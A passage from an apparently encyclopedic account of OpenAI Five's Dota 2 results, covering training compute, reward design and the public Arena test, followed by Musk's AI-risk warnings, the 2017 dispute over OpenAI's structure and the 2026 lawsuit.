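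OpenAI had switched to a single courier only six days before that post, and said it did not think the change had caused the losses. OpenAI Five's two losses to Team Secret in their private match support this, because it still had the extra couriers then. The engineers also made rushed changes. After the first loss, they lowered the rewards for kills and gold, hoping that the bots would concentrate on winning, Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register. In the days before the tournament, they had repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Berner and colleagues later concluded that intuition under time pressure was not the best way to choose such settings.

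OG had won The International in 2018, and OpenAI Five beat them 2–0 the following April. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reported that OG opened with a line-up meant to exploit the bots' supposed weakness against early ambushes and random events. OG killed several bots about five minutes in, and OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and estimated its chance at 95%.

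Irpan pointed out that OG were no longer the best team, as GosuGamers ranked them eleventh. He did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten several other professional teams and could keep training.

### What made it possible

#### Scale

OpenAI measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for a day. OpenAI estimated 8 for the 1v1 bot, 11 for the June 2018 system and 35 for the August one. Berner and colleagues estimated 770 for the system that beat OG, nearly a hundred times the figure for the 1v1 bot.

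OpenAI attributed the improvement since The International to one major change, eight times more training compute. It had expected to need new ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to plan in large steps as well as small ones. But compute was probably not the only cause. Three days after the second loss, the team enlarged the network from about 44 million adjustable numbers to 157 million, and kept adding to what it could observe and do. After the OG match, they trained a new system, called Rerun, from random numbers using the final code. It used only 150 petaflop/s-days and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Scale was clearly necessary, but much of the 770 petaflop/s-days used to train OpenAI Five went to learning under older code and settings.

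#### A longer planning horizon

OpenAI Five made 7.5 observations a second. With γ, the discount factor for future rewards, at its starting value of 0.998, the number of observations n after which a reward counts half as much is

0.998<sup>n</sup> = 1/2, so n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.998) ≈ 346

and 346 / 7.5 is about 46 seconds. At that setting, a reward five minutes away counts for only about 1% of its value, so giving up gold now for a tower later would rarely look worthwhile. By June 2018, OpenAI was raising γ to 0.9997 during training. The same calculation gives a half-life of about 2,310 observations, or just over five minutes.

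Berner and colleagues tested this by training a skilled version further with different horizons. Versions trained with longer horizons won more often, though the benefit shrank as horizons grew. Rerun beat OpenAI Five even though its horizon never reached the longest one OpenAI Five had used.

#### Team spirit

The five networks had no channel for talking to each other. OpenAI encouraged cooperation through the reward, using a weight called team spirit:

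r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is what hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team average, and τ is team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the others earn nothing. With τ at 0, that hero keeps the whole point. With τ at 0.3, it gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With τ at 1, each hero gets 0.2.

Sharing all rewards from the start would make learning harder, because a hero would often be rewarded for a teammate's actions. So OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short tests, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best late in training, but their tests did not run that long.

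#### Keeping a trained network

Valve kept changing the game while OpenAI Five trained. The team moved to a new version eight days before the OG match, which would have been impossible if they had needed to restart training. Instead, they extended the surgery they had first tried in Seattle and used it more than twenty times in ten months.

OpenAI also introduced new abilities gradually. When the network first controlled when to spend gold to revive a dead hero, it did so badly, and the whole team's strategy began to adapt to games full of such mistakes. OpenAI fixed this by starting with the ability enabled in none of the training games and slowly raising the share to all of them.

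Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months instead of 10, but they call this comparison naive because the team would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Surgery also had a drawback, as the much-altered network levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun.

### The public test

After the OG match, N0tail of OG said that his team would win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if they could play 50. OpenAI knew that people could exploit the 1v1 bot, and wanted to know whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone play against the system online, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

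OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams according to Berner and colleagues, or 22 according to Player.One. In 3,140 of the wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes right after the draft. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gave 4,075 wins, which is the number left without the abandoned games and makes the win rate 99.0%. That rate probably understates slightly how well OpenAI Five played, since many of the people who left were losing.

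The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* credits it to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams won in the first 1,000 games, about as many games as people had played against the 1v1 bot in Seattle.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work on hand-written bots. The results mostly support him. The players who won had an average rating of 6,500, and nearly two-thirds held the game's top rank, so they were skilled players rather than beginners who had picked up a trick. But Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that a single team won ten of the 42 games that humans won. Luck can't explain that when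 other teams were losing 99 games in 100. OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, so a team that found a winning tactic could reuse it. Either this team was exceptionally good or it had found a weakness, and the test lasted only four days.

The players also had fewer tricks available than in a normal game. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI trained at full scale with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, the agents reached only about the 95th percentile of players, too low for the match against OG.

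Later research on the board game Go showed that a self-play system can beat every human and still have such a weakness. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by luring it into serious blunders. People learned to copy the method. In work published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

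## Musk's warning and the dispute over OpenAI's structure

Musk was not in the arena when the bot beat Dendi, but he posted several tweets that night, which GeekWire reprinted. He first ranked the game above chess and Go, then thanked Microsoft for the use of its Azure cloud, adding that the bot had "required massive processing power". Anyone who wasn't concerned about AI safety should be, he wrote next, because AI posed vastly "more risk than North Korea." The tweet included a picture of a poster that read "In the end the machines will win". He also called for regulation, writing that nobody likes it, but that cars, planes, food and drugs are all regulated because they can endanger the public, and AI should be too.

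### The North Korea comparison

North Korea's government had just said it was "examining" plans for a missile strike near Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, as Live Science (2017) reported. Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, interpreted the tweet as a reference to that threat.

Musk used the match to repeat a warning he had been giving for years. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That November, according to The New York Times (2018), Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner with the company's AI researchers, who tried and failed to talk him out of his fear of AI. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (AI Business, *AI Scientists reaction to Elon Musk*, 2017). Zuckerberg publicly disagreed.

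Musk was also the bot's main backer. He donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He later said in court that he had funded a technology he feared because, when OpenAI began, Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

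### Whether the match supported the warning

The bot could only play Shadow Fiend against another Shadow Fiend and was no danger to anybody, so its win is weak evidence for or against Musk's claim that AI was a greater risk than North Korea. Musk also gave no time frame. North Korea had missiles and was threatening to use them that month, while the danger from AI lay in systems that nobody had built. North Korea was clearly the greater risk over the next month, though Musk could have been right over several decades.

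Reza Zadeh, a machine-learning researcher, objected on Twitter that AI on its own would not endanger people for the foreseeable future. He wrote that it might if combined with weapons, so governments should regulate the weapons. In what looks like a reply, Musk complained of people so convinced of their own intelligence that they couldn't imagine anyone doing what they couldn't. This does not answer Zadeh's point. Musk gave a better answer to someone who asked how anyone could regulate software that a lone hacker might write in a garage. He wrote that AI was too complex for that and took a team of the world's best researchers with "massive computing resources", as OpenAI's bot certainly did.

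Ryan Calo, a robotics law specialist at the University of Washington, disputed warnings of an AI apocalypse more generally, arguing that nothing in the research literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal (quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society). Yves Bergquist, who ran a data and analytics project, published a rebuttal that distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most kinds of thinking (ETCentric's *In Response to Elon Musk and His Concerns About AI Safety* (2017)). The Dota bot was clearly narrow, but Musk was warning about future systems, and the limits of AI in 2017 do not show how long they would last. Finlay and Cianciolo (2017), in *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is*, sided with him a week after the match.

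The bot's rapid improvement is the best argument for linking the match to Musk's warning. OpenAI wrote on 16 August that the bot had gone from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals in a month. If AI can go from below human level to above it that quickly, a government that waits for a dangerous system before writing rules may act too late. Musk had similarly urged the governors in July to regulate AI before it became a grave threat. The bot's progress supports acting early, but it has no bearing on North Korea.

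It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond games. Brockman said after the match that the bot was a step towards systems that could learn messy real-world tasks, "like being a surgeon". But the bot improved quickly because it could play 300 years of Dota a day in a simulator, with a clear winner in every game, and a trainee surgeon has neither that much practice nor such clear results to learn from. Andreas Theodorou, a games AI researcher at the University of Bath, told The Verge that the bot had not seemed flexible enough, since players beat it with odd strategies that wouldn't have troubled a person. Brockman replied that the bot would not fall for these strategies again once it had learned them.

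Shivon Zilis worked for OpenAI and kept Musk informed about it. In April 2018 she emailed him that, according to Altman, the sharp rise in the Dota bots' performance was making some staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

Other commentators mostly objected to the publicity. Crosbie wrote in Inverse that Musk's "quick cry of victory" had somewhat obscured the real achievement, because 1v1 was a sideshow, and Savov took a similar view of the format. Irpan thought it would be "massively irresponsible" to speculate about what the bot meant for the field before OpenAI released more details. He recalled the alarmist headlines about a program that had beaten an expert fighter pilot in a simulator but turned out to be mostly if-then rules. The Dota bot had learned far more for itself than that program had.

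### What OpenAI told Musk about computing power

Musk knew about the "massive processing power" because OpenAI had spent the summer asking him for more of it. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the period while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. It chose them to support its case, though other documents have since become public through the court.

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's co-founders, told Musk that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it covered only the 1v1 game and used a very small network. He said OpenAI would need more computing power just to win at 1v1, and the five-player game would take experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten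 times as many GPUs within two months. He also predicted that OpenAI would solve 1v1 in a month, but it took about two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

Sutskever wrote again on 12 July, under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. He thought spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He expected OpenAI's funding needs to grow along with its results.

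OpenAI now dates its realisation that it needed billions of dollars to "early 2017" and connects it with Dota. The emails it offers as evidence are from June and July, and the July request was for millions, with the billions as a long-range estimate. Dota was only one of Sutskever's reasons, though it was the project where OpenAI had seen the effect of more computing power for itself. He also pointed to Google, which had used a hundred times the usual computing power to design an image classifier (a program that labels pictures), and to Facebook, which had spread one training run over 256 GPUs.

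Musk's lawyers wrote in a document for the trial that in 2017 he personally called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for more discounted computing for the Dota project, and that Nadella agreed. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* quoted the document, which gives one side's proposed version of the facts. The lawyers also quoted emails from the day of the match, in which Nadella congratulated Musk and the other founders and Musk answered, "Will make sure people know about Microsoft's help." He did so in a tweet about Azure.

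### The talks about a for-profit company

Musk and Brockman met on 13 July 2017, four weeks before the match, and Brockman described the meeting to Zilis in text messages. They had agreed to announce the bot around The International. Musk suggested a game against the best player from the winning team. OpenAI had planned to announce in advance that its bot had beaten the best 1v1 player and then let people at the tournament play it, but Brockman preferred Musk's suggestion. The idea of a showpiece match therefore seems to have come at least partly from Musk.

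At the same meeting, they discussed a merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and then OpenAI's legal form. According to Brockman, Musk said that a non-profit had definitely been the right structure at the start but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans as a possible further reason to "change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project.

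On the night of the match, Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to ask for a meeting the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." He did not specify the step in the part of the email that OpenAI published, but given the conversations in July, he most likely meant the for-profit company. If so, the win set the timing of a change that the founders had already been discussing.

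They negotiated for about six weeks. On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a list of Brockman and Sutskever's open questions, with one fixed condition, that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go start a company. In early September, he was firm about wanting 50 to 60% of the equity, according to messages between Zilis and Brockman.

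On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would in practice hold one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His four seats out of seven would be a majority, but he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, which would reduce his share to a third or a quarter. OpenAI's summary quotes only the part about initial control, though it prints the full email underneath.

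In 2026, Musk told the jury that he had intended his majority interest to dilute quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). The email supports his stated intention. But he also wanted all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept him in control.

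Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever backed away from the proposed structure, writing in an email that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

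Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up.

Musk's lawyers later argued that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) answered with fuller notes of a September 2017 call, in which he talked about moving from a non-profit to something that was essentially philanthropic but also a company. He added that the non-profit should still exist "in some form". The notes show that he was willing to have a for-profit, and he testified that he had not opposed one as long as "the tail" did not "wag the dog". He described a for-profit arm with limited profits that would cease to exist once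 someone had worked out AGI.

The most awkward document for OpenAI is a set of private notes that Brockman wrote on 6 November 2017. He wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company, and that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and then converted it three months later, "it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining why they should not accept Musk's terms, and that they never accepted them. That is a fair reading of the remark about lying, but Brockman also wrote that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him in the end about still wanting a for-profit without him.

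Brockman was counting on Dota to help with funding. He wrote in the same notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and would be in a "totally diff world" after the robot hand it was developing and a five-player Dota bot.

Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that the field had produced two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's 1v1 Dota bot. Musk still left the board in February, telling staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

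In March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The company limits how much its investors can earn. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance and that he only asked it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

### Dota in court

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control, and had wanted his children to inherit that control (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Altman said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

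Brockman used Dota to explain why OpenAI had come to need money. He testified the first learned Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the AI got twice as good. "There was no limit," he said, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*. He also said DeepMind was working on something similar with another game but had nothing yet, and that this contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release the technology openly.

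The weekly pace is probably an exaggeration. Going from 16 cores to the 60,000 that OpenAI later reported takes about 12 doublings (60,000 / 16 = 3,750, and log<sub>2</sub> 3,750 ≈ 11.9). OpenAI got its first reinforcement learning result on 1 March 2017, 23 weeks before the match. If the bot was running on 16 cores then, the number of cores doubled about every two weeks. Brockman's earlier essay also gave a pace of about two weeks. "Twice as good" has no clear meaning on a scale such as TrueSkill.

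Brockman also had a lot at stake, as a defendant whose share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion (Newsday (2026)). But in June 2017, long before the lawsuit, Sutskever had told Musk that adding computing power was still improving the bot, so Brockman's word is not the only evidence for his main point.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying that substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public (2026)). OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off date for each claim, which fell in 2021 or 2022, as The American Bazaar reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit structure (Fortune (2026)), so the verdict does not settle whose account of 2017 is right. Musk called it a "terrible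 precedent", according to PBS, and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win.
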